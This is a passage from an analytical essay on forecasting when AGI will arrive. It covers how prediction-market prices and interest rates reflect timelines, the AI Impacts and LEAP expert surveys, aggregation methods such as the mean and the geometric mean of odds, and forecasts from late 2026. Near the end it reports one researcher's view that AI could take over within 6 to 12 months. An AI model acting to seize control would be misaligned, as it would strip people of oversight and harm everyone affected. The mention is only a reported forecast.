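With p at 70%, r at 4% and T at nine years, the price is 0.70 / 1.42, or $0.49. Someone who read that price as a probability would underestimate p by 21 points.

The error can go either way, because No shares lose value too. A No share is worth 0.30 / 1.42, or 21 cents, which corresponds to a Yes price of 79 cents. So a trader who is sure of the 70% buys Yes below 49 cents, buys No when Yes is above 79, and has no reason to trade in between. A price of 60 cents on a nine-year market could therefore persist even if every trader believed the chance was 45%, or if every trader believed it was 85%. Traders who plan to resell sooner will narrow this range, but only if someone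 else is willing to buy.

Paying interest on positions reduces the problem. Kalshi pays 3.25% on all positions and on cash, according to Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem*. At that rate, the nine-year contract needs to gain only another 0.75% a year to match a 4% return, so it is worth about 65 cents. Polymarket has paid 4% on some questions, with the stated aim of keeping long-term prices accurate. None of the 13 questions on its published list was about AGI; they covered elections, political leaders and the war in Ukraine.

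Discounting has little effect on the AGI prices in the table because their deadlines are close. For a buyer on Kalshi in April 2026, a price of 44 cents for an announcement before 2030 corresponded to a probability of about 45% after discounting. Polymarket's contract had seven months left in early June. A real-money contract on AGI by 2036 that paid no interest would be much harder to interpret as a probability.

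The payout on Yes may also be worth less to the winner, which makes Yes less attractive than its probability would suggest. An extra dollar matters less if AI has made everyone far richer, and nobody can collect if AI has killed everyone.

### What bonds and shares imply

The same logic applies to bonds, where far more money is at stake. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. Both groups would lend less and borrow more, which would push rates up. A standard formula for the real rate is

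r = ρ + δ + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, δ the yearly risk of extinction, g the growth of consumption and γ how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

If ρ is 1%, δ is zero, γ is 1 and growth is 2%, the real rate is 3%. The median forecast among 35 Metaculus forecasters for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year. If investors were certain that AGI would arrive at the end of 2030 and that consumption would then grow at 7.4%, the real rate on a 30-year bond would be about 7.7%. The real yield on 30-year US government bonds was roughly 2.5% in 2025. The simple parameters make the exact level unreliable, but they don't explain a gap of five points, so bond investors as a group were not confident that such a large AI boom would come so soon.

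The argument is much weaker against investors who think such a boom is possible but uncertain. A bond's price averages the value of its payout over all the futures, and the payout is worth most in those where people stay relatively poor. If q is the probability of the boom, the price of a bond paying $1 after 30 years is

(1 − q) × e^(−0.9) + q × e^(−2.3)

If q is 50%, the implied rate is 4.6%, well below the halfway point of 5.3%. If q is 20%, the implied rate is 3.5%, only half a percentage point above the rate with no boom. Government borrowing or a change in inflation policy could easily hide a difference that small.

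Interest rates could also stay low despite expected AI growth if the gains went mainly to a few owners of AI companies and everyone else saved more for fear of losing their jobs. The median Metaculus forecast is that 39.7% of the US population will be employed five years after AGI, compared with about 60% now, although only 28 people made forecasts. Investors may also be wrong. Those who expect a boom could bet against long-term bonds, but they might have to wait years for others to agree, and a bet on extinction never pays out. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors don't widely and confidently believe AGI is imminent, but poor evidence that they expect progress to stall.

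Share prices are even harder to interpret, because expected AI profits raise them while the higher interest rates that should come with rapid growth lower them. At 20 times yearly profits, a $1.6 trillion valuation for Anthropic would require about $80 billion in profit a year. The company might earn that by selling AI with 2026 abilities to many more customers, so even a very high share price can be compatible with stalled progress.

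### AI systems as forecasters

In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for when an AI would be better than humans at forecasting on the site was January 2031. But by summer 2026, ten of the site's professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. In the summer's open tournament, the Metaculus Cup, AI agents held five of the top ten places in late August, including first (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

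The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, but its criticism of the benchmark is fair. The criticism doesn't apply to Wilson's comparison, which used fresh human forecasts. Market prices are a tougher standard, and Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten the prices they were shown.

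These contests mostly use questions that resolve within months, so they don't show that an AI can predict when AGI will arrive better than people can. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, treats the extent to which this success carries over to other kinds of question, starting with conditional forecasts, as an open problem. Among humans, skill on ordinary questions hasn't carried over well to questions about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did.

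## What expert surveys measure and what they say now

The organisers of an expert survey choose whom to ask, whereas almost anyone can forecast on Metaculus. Two such surveys regularly cover human-level AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys researchers who have published at top AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends monthly questions to a standing group of AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments).

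### Four rounds of AI Impacts' survey

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four survey rounds, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest. For AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the organisers contacted researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, as they had in 2016. The 2023 round was much larger because they added four more publication venues. The questions have stayed almost identical, so a change in the answers probably reflects a change of opinion.

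AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asks about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, so either milestone could be reached before any employer has bought the machines.

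In 2016 the combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance by 2061. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* put that date at 2059, though later figures imply 2060. In October 2023 it was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. After barely changing in six years, the date had moved 13 years earlier in one round. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, although the researchers from the four extra venues might account for some of the shift.

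All these dates are conditional on human scientific activity continuing "without major negative disruption". That condition excludes a world war and perhaps a worldwide ban on AI research, but respondents still have to allow for technical dead ends.

AI Impacts ran the latest round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, under a title describing advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". According to Todd, the median researcher surveyed expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. But by October 2026, AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems.

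Forecast dates from 2023 are still in use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field from early 2026, uses 2047 as the figure from the latest large expert survey. By December 2026, the opinions behind that figure were more than three years old.

### Every task and every job

In 2023, researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116, a gap of 69 years. In 2022, the two dates were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years.

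This gap is hard to justify. A job consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, someone could build machines to do every job. A consistent forecaster who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 should give full automation at least a 50% chance by then. Few respondents could have noticed the contradiction, because AI Impacts shows most questions to only a random 5% to 50% of them. But random groups of this size should have similar views, so the wording must account for most of the difference.

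The word "occupation" may bring to mind the jobs that seem hardest to automate, while "every task" remains abstract. Some respondents may also have thought the question was about adoption, which the survey did not ask about. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes full automation this way, as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". Researchers hurrying through a questionnaire could easily have misread the milestone as these specialists did when reviewing the field.

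The 2116 date alone is therefore weak evidence about the chance of a stall, because it may partly reflect a belief that companies and regulators will take decades to adopt machines that already work. The 2047 date has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out the answers about full automation. AI Impacts admitted that leaving them out biased its 2022 aggregate, and including them would have made the date later.

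### Asking for a year or for a chance

AI Impacts also varies the way it asks about dates. Some respondents estimate how many years until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. Others estimate the chance that it will arrive within a set number of years, such as 10 or 20. A researcher who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "20 years" to the first version and "50%" to the second.

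In practice, people give later dates when asked for a probability rather than a year. AI Impacts assigns the formats at random and keeps each respondent on the same one, so the effect can't come from optimists choosing one version. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three pairs of year and probability and combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines this procedure. The 2047 date therefore combines answers to both formats.

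Wording can matter far more when the probability is small. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, describes an earlier survey by the same institute on the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people answered in percentages. When the question asked for odds of "1 in X" and listed examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

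The examples probably accounted for much of the effect, by reminding people how small a probability can be. There is no reason to expect an effect that large on a forecast near 50%. But a survey that asked directly for the chance of a ten-year stall in AI would need to try several wordings, especially if most people thought the chance was low.

### LEAP and its definition of AGI

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper that introduced LEAP, describes an expert panel that includes computer scientists, economists, technologists, industry leaders and policy researchers. Members of the public also answer questions for comparison. Panelists explain their forecasts in writing. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters usually give similar answers, but where they differ,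 the experts tend to expect more progress.

LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, covered AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

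A footnote in the same post gives a shorter definition, which requires a commercial system to beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. It sets a higher performance standard than the longer definition and has no price limit. The post uses the longer definition for the forecasts below.

| | HLMI (AI Impacts) | Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | AGI (LEAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
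| Physical work | Included | Included | Excluded |
| Standard | Better than human workers at every task | Better than human workers in every occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of tasks in each occupation |
| Cost | Below human labour | Below human labour | Up to five times human labour |
| Must be on sale | No | No | Yes |
| Date of forecast | October 2023 | October 2023 | April–May 2026 |
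| Even chance by | 2047 | 2116 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

LEAP's definition looks easier to meet than HLMI's because it excludes physical work and allows a much higher price. But its forecast date is later, and its panel answered two and a half years after the HLMI survey. The two surveys asked different people and combined their answers differently, so the comparison doesn't show that experts have become more pessimistic. In mid-2026, the median Metaculus forecast for general AI was November 2030, but a system can meet that question's four conditions without outperforming professionals in every office job.

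The way LEAP will settle its question may also push the date back. Panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. This gives the question a clear answer, unlike "when will AGI arrive?", but forecasters also have to guess how other people will vote, and the panel of 2050 will have different members. Because the definition covers every non-physical occupation, a dispute over one difficult profession could delay agreement for years.

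### From 2050 to 2057

The median expert gives an 80% probability that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, experts give a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also give 80%, with a median year of 2047.

A reader who takes 2050 as the experts' median for AGI has dropped the 20% of cases in which the panel never agrees or does so only after 2100. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% brings them back:

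| By the end of | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50/80, or 62.5%. This figure is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median falls around 2057 if probability rises steadily between those years. By the same method, the lower quartile is about 2042. The upper quartile requires a conditional chance of 93.75%, which is reached between 2065 and 2100. For superforecasters, the chance by 2047 is 40%.

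These figures are approximate because they multiply one median by another, and the panelist with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the next. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 30%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 70%, 30% and 50% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's own two answers gives a 66.5%, 24% and 15% chance of AGI by 2050, so the true median is 24%.

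The shortcut can also underestimate the median. If the same three people had given conditional chances of 50%, 60% and 20%, the shortcut would still yield 40%, but the true median would be 47.5%. The shortcut is exact when the panelists rank in the same order on both questions, so that whoever is most confident of AGI this century also expects it soonest. The two rankings seem likely to be similar, in which case the true median is probably close to 2057. Checking this would require each panelist's answers to both questions.

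The remaining 20% covers not only a stall but also wars, bans, slow progress and a panel failing to agree on whether a system qualifies. LEAP has a more direct question about slow, moderate and rapid progress to 2030, though critics have objected to its wording.

In the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Two days after the wave closed, the US government ordered a suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. A restriction that did count might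 not slow progress much, since a company could keep training better models while it waited for permission to release one.

### A modest rise in expected impact

LEAP's eighth wave also repeated a question from its first, which ran in the summer of 2025. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards. Electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9, while level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans.

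In spring 2026, experts gave an average probability of 35% to AI being at level 8 by 2040, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. That leaves 30% for level 7 and below. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, with 34%, 23% and 8.5% for the top three levels.

The best evidence that people changed their minds comes from the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both waves, because a different mix of respondents can't explain a shift in their answers. The mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among these experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among the superforecasters. In the earlier wave, the superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level, but in 2026 they most often chose "technology of the century". The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

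Still, most participants changed their forecasts little after nine months of fast progress in AI. About 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast of AI's importance, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than that.

The scale measures social impact, which can keep growing during a stall, so a forecaster could have raised her expected level without thinking a stall any less likely.

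### Who answers and who does not

For its 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers, everyone it could contact from six top venues. About 15% took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that this is normal or even high for a survey of its size, and cites a similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues with a 4% response rate. The organisers announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents about $50 each. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have less reason to sign up.

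Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey was skewed towards alarmed views. AI Impacts has a strong reply on extinction risk. Only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given little or no thought to them put the median probability of extinction or a similar outcome at 5%, the same as the whole sample.

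That reply doesn't necessarily apply to the dates. Researchers who think forecasting HLMI is pointless may be less likely to answer, and may also expect HLMI later than their colleagues do. AI Impacts looked up demographic details for many nonrespondents and found that women took part at about 66% of the overall rate. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers. People who had been undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate and expected HLMI earlier, so correcting for their lower participation would make the forecast date earlier.

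These checks make a large demographic bias unlikely, but they can't detect a difference of opinion between respondents and nonrespondents of the same sex and background. Because 85% of the researchers didn't respond, 2047 is best read as the view of those willing to spend 15 minutes on the subject.

LEAP has a different selection problem, because its organisers decide who counts as a top scientist or policy researcher. Panelists also get new questions every month, so some may not spend long on each one. Todd, who joined in August 2025, calls his forecasts for the panel "rushed".

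The choice of respondents can matter more than any of this. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with staff at Anthropic, where the survey originated. It found that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of staff think AI could by then handle at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers.

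The second gap may partly reflect real differences between jobs, since AI is further along in programming than in nursing or plumbing. That can't explain the gap over Nobel-level discoveries, because both groups were judging the same achievement. Anthropic's staff see more of what the newest models can do, but they also chose to work at an AI company and have a stake in its success. AI Impacts' respondents and LEAP's experts aren't good substitutes for either group.

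### Forecasts from before the summer

Sacher and colleagues published their results in October 2026, but they asked about discoveries and jobs and gave no date for AGI. The dates from AI Impacts and LEAP all predate the second half of 2026, so they don't reflect AI's recent results in mathematics or the 50% time horizon of 40 hours that METR measured for GPT-6 Astra in November.

Another LEAP question illustrates how much the panel may have to revise its forecasts. In spring 2026, panelists forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR at the time put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, about a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6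 Astra, its 80% horizon is about eight hours. The level that the median expert forecast for 2030 may therefore have arrived in November 2026, although METR measured GPT-6 Astra on a newer set of tasks.

Panelists who saw this would probably bring their AGI dates forward, but it is hard to guess by how much. Software is where AI has advanced fastest, but LEAP's definition requires strong performance in every non-physical occupation, including those that depend on judgment. Past revisions are not much help either. AI Impacts' date for HLMI moved by 13 years in a single round, while most LEAP panelists hardly changed their view of AI's impact during nine months of rapid progress.

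## How many judgements become one forecast

AI Impacts' date of 2047 and LEAP's date of 2050 each summarise many conflicting answers. A different formula would have produced a different year from the same answers. The formula also determines how much a minority who expect a stall can affect the published forecast, and some formulas exclude their answers entirely.

### Five forecasters, four formulas

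Suppose five people put the chance that a milestone arrives by 2030 at 90%, 80%, 50%, 10% and 2%. The arithmetic mean, also known as the linear pool, adds the probabilities and divides by the number of people:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

This gives 46%. The median is the middle answer, 50%.

The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p), so 90% becomes 9 and 10% becomes 1/9. It then multiplies the n odds together and takes the nth root:

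O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

For these five people O is 0.61, which converts back to a probability of O / (1 + O), or 38%.

Extremising moves a pooled forecast closer to 0% or 100%. The usual justification is that people with separate evidence know more together than any of them does alone, so their combined forecast should be more confident than a typical individual's. One method is to raise the pooled odds to a power k greater than 1. If k is 2, odds of 0.61 (a probability of 38%) become 0.37 (27%).

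The table shows what happens to each result if one person changes their answer.

| Formula | Original answers | If 2% becomes 0.1% | If 50% becomes 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 46% | 46% | 39% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 38% | 25% | 30% |
| Geometric mean, odds squared | 27% | 10% | 15% |

The mean barely changes when the most sceptical person goes from 2% to 0.1%, although that person now thinks the milestone is 20 times less likely. The geometric mean falls by 13 points, and an answer of exactly 0% would make it zero unless someone else said 100%. That sensitivity is useful if the sceptic has good reasons, but it also lets a careless guess distort the forecast. The median is the middle person's answer, which in a divided group may be unlike anyone else's.

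The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who give probabilities of 10% and 1%, and a reader who doesn't know which to trust. Taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 3.2%. But if one expert is right, and it is equally likely to be either, the reader's probability should be half of 10% plus half of 1%, which is the arithmetic mean, 5.5%. The geometric mean makes more sense if each expert has part of the evidence.

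### Giving recent forecasts more weight

For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It numbers the standing forecasts from oldest (n = 1) to newest and gives each a weight proportional to e^√n. With five forecasters, the newest has 32% of the weight and the oldest 9%. If the five people above forecast in the order listed, ending with the 2%, the weighted median is 10%, but in the reverse order it is 80%.

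For dates, Metaculus averages forecasters' probability curves using the same kind of weights. If all 1,900 participants in its general AI question still had active forecasts, the newest 60 or so forecasts would carry half the weight. The community date can therefore shift quickly after news, but it mostly reflects a small, changing group of forecasters.

A community forecast can also move when nobody has changed their mind. In an example from Metaculus, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, for a median of 60%. When the person who forecast 60% withdraws, the median drops to 50%.

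### Averaging dates or averaging probabilities

An analyst can combine date forecasts by averaging either probabilities or dates. To average probabilities, the analyst takes each year and averages the chances people give to arrival by then. To average dates, the analyst takes each probability, such as 50%, and averages the years in which people's forecasts reach it.

Suppose half of a group expects a milestone between 2027 and 2031, most likely in 2029. The other half expects a long stall first and puts the milestone between 2050 and 2070, most likely in 2060. Averaging their dates gives a forecast that runs from mid-2038 to mid-2050 with a single peak in the mid-2040s, although nobody in the group thinks the milestone could arrive in the 2040s. Averaging their probabilities keeps both peaks, with a 50% chance that the milestone arrives by 2031, no chance that it arrives in the next 19 years,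 and the other 50% from 2050.

Even the second forecast is misleading if someone reduces it to a median. With 51 of 101 people in the early camp, the median falls in late 2030. If one of them moves to the late camp, the median jumps to 2051.

Real survey answers can be polarised. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave to full automation of labour by 2080 and by 2100, and found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. Answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were less divided.

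Another problem with averaging dates is that they have no upper limit. When AI Impacts asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of full automation, the median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 because a few people had typed enormous numbers.

### How AI Impacts draws its curve

AI Impacts averages probabilities. Its analysts fit a gamma distribution, a standard curve with two adjustable parameters, to each respondent's three answers, then take the mean of all the curves at every year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a date of 2047 for HLMI, which is the year this averaged curve reaches 50%.

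A curve with two parameters usually can't pass through three points, and Adamczewski found that the poorest fits matched two of the points but not the third. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Such errors mostly averaged out, since the pooled forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski switched to curves that pass through all three points.

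Even a well-fitted gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the milestone never arrives can express this only through very late dates.

Replacing the mean with the median matters more. In every case Adamczewski plotted, the median curve starts below the mean and later overtakes it, so it gives less probability to both very early and very late arrival. His own summary uses medians and gives the questions about tasks and occupations equal weight, which gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2073. He says he has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. He couldn't use the geometric mean of odds because in nearly every year many of the fitted curves were practically at 0% or 100%.

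### How LEAP reports a typical expert

On most questions, LEAP asks each panelist for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile and publishes the median answer to each. These medians describe a typical expert but leave out most of the disagreement between experts. If LEAP surveyed the 101 people above, with 51 in the early camp, it would report a median date of 2029 and quartiles about 14 months apart, with no sign that the other 50 expect the milestone around 2060.

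LEAP's quartiles for AGI, 2039 and 2065, are not comparable with those on Metaculus. Metaculus pools each forecaster's whole probability curve, so its range covers disagreement between forecasters as well as each one's own uncertainty. LEAP's range would be wider if LEAP pooled forecasts the same way.

For questions about competing scenarios, LEAP reports averages instead, because medians needn't add up to 100%. Suppose three people divide their probability between slow, moderate and rapid progress as 60/30/10, 20/60/20 and 10/30/60. The medians are 20%, 30% and 20%, which add up to only 70%, while the averages are 30%, 40% and 30%.

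LEAP also weights its experts so that computer science, economics, industry and policy each count for a quarter. Policy specialists made up 34% of respondents and industry staff 20%, so this adjustment alone makes an answer from industry count about 1.7 times as much as one from policy. This probably matters little, since *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found only small differences between the four groups' forecasts.

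### Is the averaged curve too wide?

For some questions, LEAP publishes a pooled distribution, a weighted average of curves fitted to individual answers. Across the questions that allowed for uncertainty, 49% of the total variation came from individuals' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them.

Averaging curves in this way usually produces too wide a range if each forecaster's own range is right. Let V be the average variance of the individual forecasts and D the variance between their central estimates. The pooled curve has variance V + D. But averaging the central estimates partly cancels errors in different directions, so the expected squared error of the average estimate is only V − D. The pooled variance is too large by 2D, a result that Knüppel and Krüger (2021) derived under certain conditions.

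LEAP's experts don't seem to meet those conditions. V is 49% of the total and D is 51%, so V − D is slightly negative, which is impossible for a squared error. The experts' individual ranges must be too narrow unless the panel's average turns out to be almost exactly right on question after question. The split is approximate because LEAP had to guess the shape of each curve beyond the quartiles, but the experts still disagree too much for all of them to be as certain as they say. In that case, the extra width of the averaged curve corrects for overconfidence, and a reader has little reason to narrow the curve.

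### A minority that expects a stall

Suppose ten people estimate the chance that AI progress stalls before 2030. Eight say 2% and two say 60%.

| Formula | Chance of a stall |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 14% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.6% |
| Median | 2% |
| Geometric mean, odds squared | 0.2% |

The highest figure is about 60 times the lowest, although every row uses the same ten answers. The squared version is lower than any individual's forecast. The median would be the same if the two dissenters had said 3% or 99%.

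The arithmetic mean is the best of these if the group disagrees about how AI works, for example about whether current methods will run out of room for improvement. One side is then broadly right, and averaging the log odds gives the wrong quantity. But the mean is easy to distort. If the two dissenters counted slower progress as a stall, their misunderstanding accounts for most of the 14%. Written explanations, which LEAP collects, can show whether they did.

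### Extremising depends on who knows what

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses a coin to show when extremising works. The coin may be biased, with every bias equally likely, and two people forecast whether it will land heads tomorrow. If both watch the same practice flip come up heads, each should say 2/3, and the pooled forecast should also be 2/3. If they watch different flips and both see heads, each should still say 2/3, but the two heads together justify a pooled forecast of 3/4. Someone who sees only the two forecasts can't tell which case applies.

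The right amount of extremising therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Suppose the five people in the first example started from even odds and then found completely separate evidence. It would then be correct to multiply their odds together, which is the same as setting k to 5, and the pooled forecast would be about 8% instead of 38%.

The right adjustment to an average forecast also depends on where the forecasters started. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) recommends moving the average away from the marginal mean, which for a yes-or-no event is how often such events happen in general and may be far from 50%. Suppose events of some kind happen 10% of the time, and two people with separate evidence both say 30%. Each has found reasons to triple the usual figure, and combining those reasons gives 62%. A formula that squares the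 odds treats 50% as the starting point, so it wrongly lowers the forecast to 16%. Forecasters have no agreed starting point for AGI by 2030 or for a stall in AI.

People who forecast AI progress also share much of their evidence, such as the same METR chart and company announcements. On Metaculus they can see the community forecast, except for a period after a question opens, so later answers may partly copy earlier ones. If ten people say 70% because they all read the same chart, the pooled forecast should be 70%. Squaring the odds raises it to 84% without any new evidence.

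Agreement among AI forecasters is a poor reason to extremise their combined forecast, since reading the same sources would also make them agree. Extremising would be easier to defend if a chip engineer, an economist and an AI researcher had reached similar dates using separate information from their own fields.

### Which formula has done best

Theory favours some extremising on ordinary questions. Satopää and Ungar proved that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best use of the forecasters' information. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) showed that when some forecasters know more than others, a small push away from 50% is more likely to improve a pooled forecast than to harm it. That result applies to pools that average probabilities on a scale other than log odds, and it does not guarantee an improvement on any single question. *Are You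 Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) proved that extremising by a fixed factor can beat plain averaging when people forecast quantities, but left open whether a more complicated method would do better.

Tests on real forecasts support the same conclusion. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, compared many methods on three datasets, and most beat both the simple average and the median. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes taking the geometric mean of odds and then extremising it as a state-of-the-art method.

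The gains can be small, though. Until November 2024 Metaculus maintained a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with better records and also extremised. Metaculus justified the extremising as a correction for cognitive biases, not as a way to combine separate evidence. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. For questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107 and the recency-weighted median 0.108. The forum post *exploring metaculus community predictions* gives 0.122 and 0.127 across all questions. Being about seven percentage points away from the correct probability every time would worsen a forecaster's score by 0.005. According to the same post, the gap between the two aggregates can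 be larger in some categories, including AI.

These results are a weak guide to forecasts of AI decades ahead. On a forecasting site, analysts can use hundreds of resolved questions to work out whose answers deserve more weight and which value of k performs best. AGI will arrive at most once, and nobody has a record of forecasting similar events. Superforecasters, the best-tested forecasters, may not deserve extra weight either, since they underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did.

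The arithmetic mean is the safer default for forecasting a stall or a distant milestone, because it needs no estimate of how much evidence people share and it preserves minority views. The mean should still be reported with the range of answers. Adamczewski's pooled estimate of the chance that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048 was 20%, but the middle half of AI Impacts' respondents gave answers from 1% to 60%.

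## Why forecasters disagree and how likely they think slow progress is

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecast that AI good enough to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027. Six months earlier, LEAP's median expert had forecast AGI around 2050. These dates are so far apart that it makes little sense to combine them without knowing why they differ.

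### The spread in late 2026

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when two AI milestones will arrive, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which exists once an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the authors think this will probably happen in 2027. The second is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They put its chance of arriving before 2028 at 35–65%.

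Others who follow the field closely are less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

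In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people have moved their forecast dates too quickly. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's November finding that AI progress at Anthropic had sped up, but grew increasingly uncomfortable with that endorsement.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its mind

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates first moved later, then earlier. Eli Lifland's median for AGI, by which the project means TED-AI, was 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 that November, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. He attributed the move to 2035 to early results from a new model. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, in large part because its builders now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all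 the coding.

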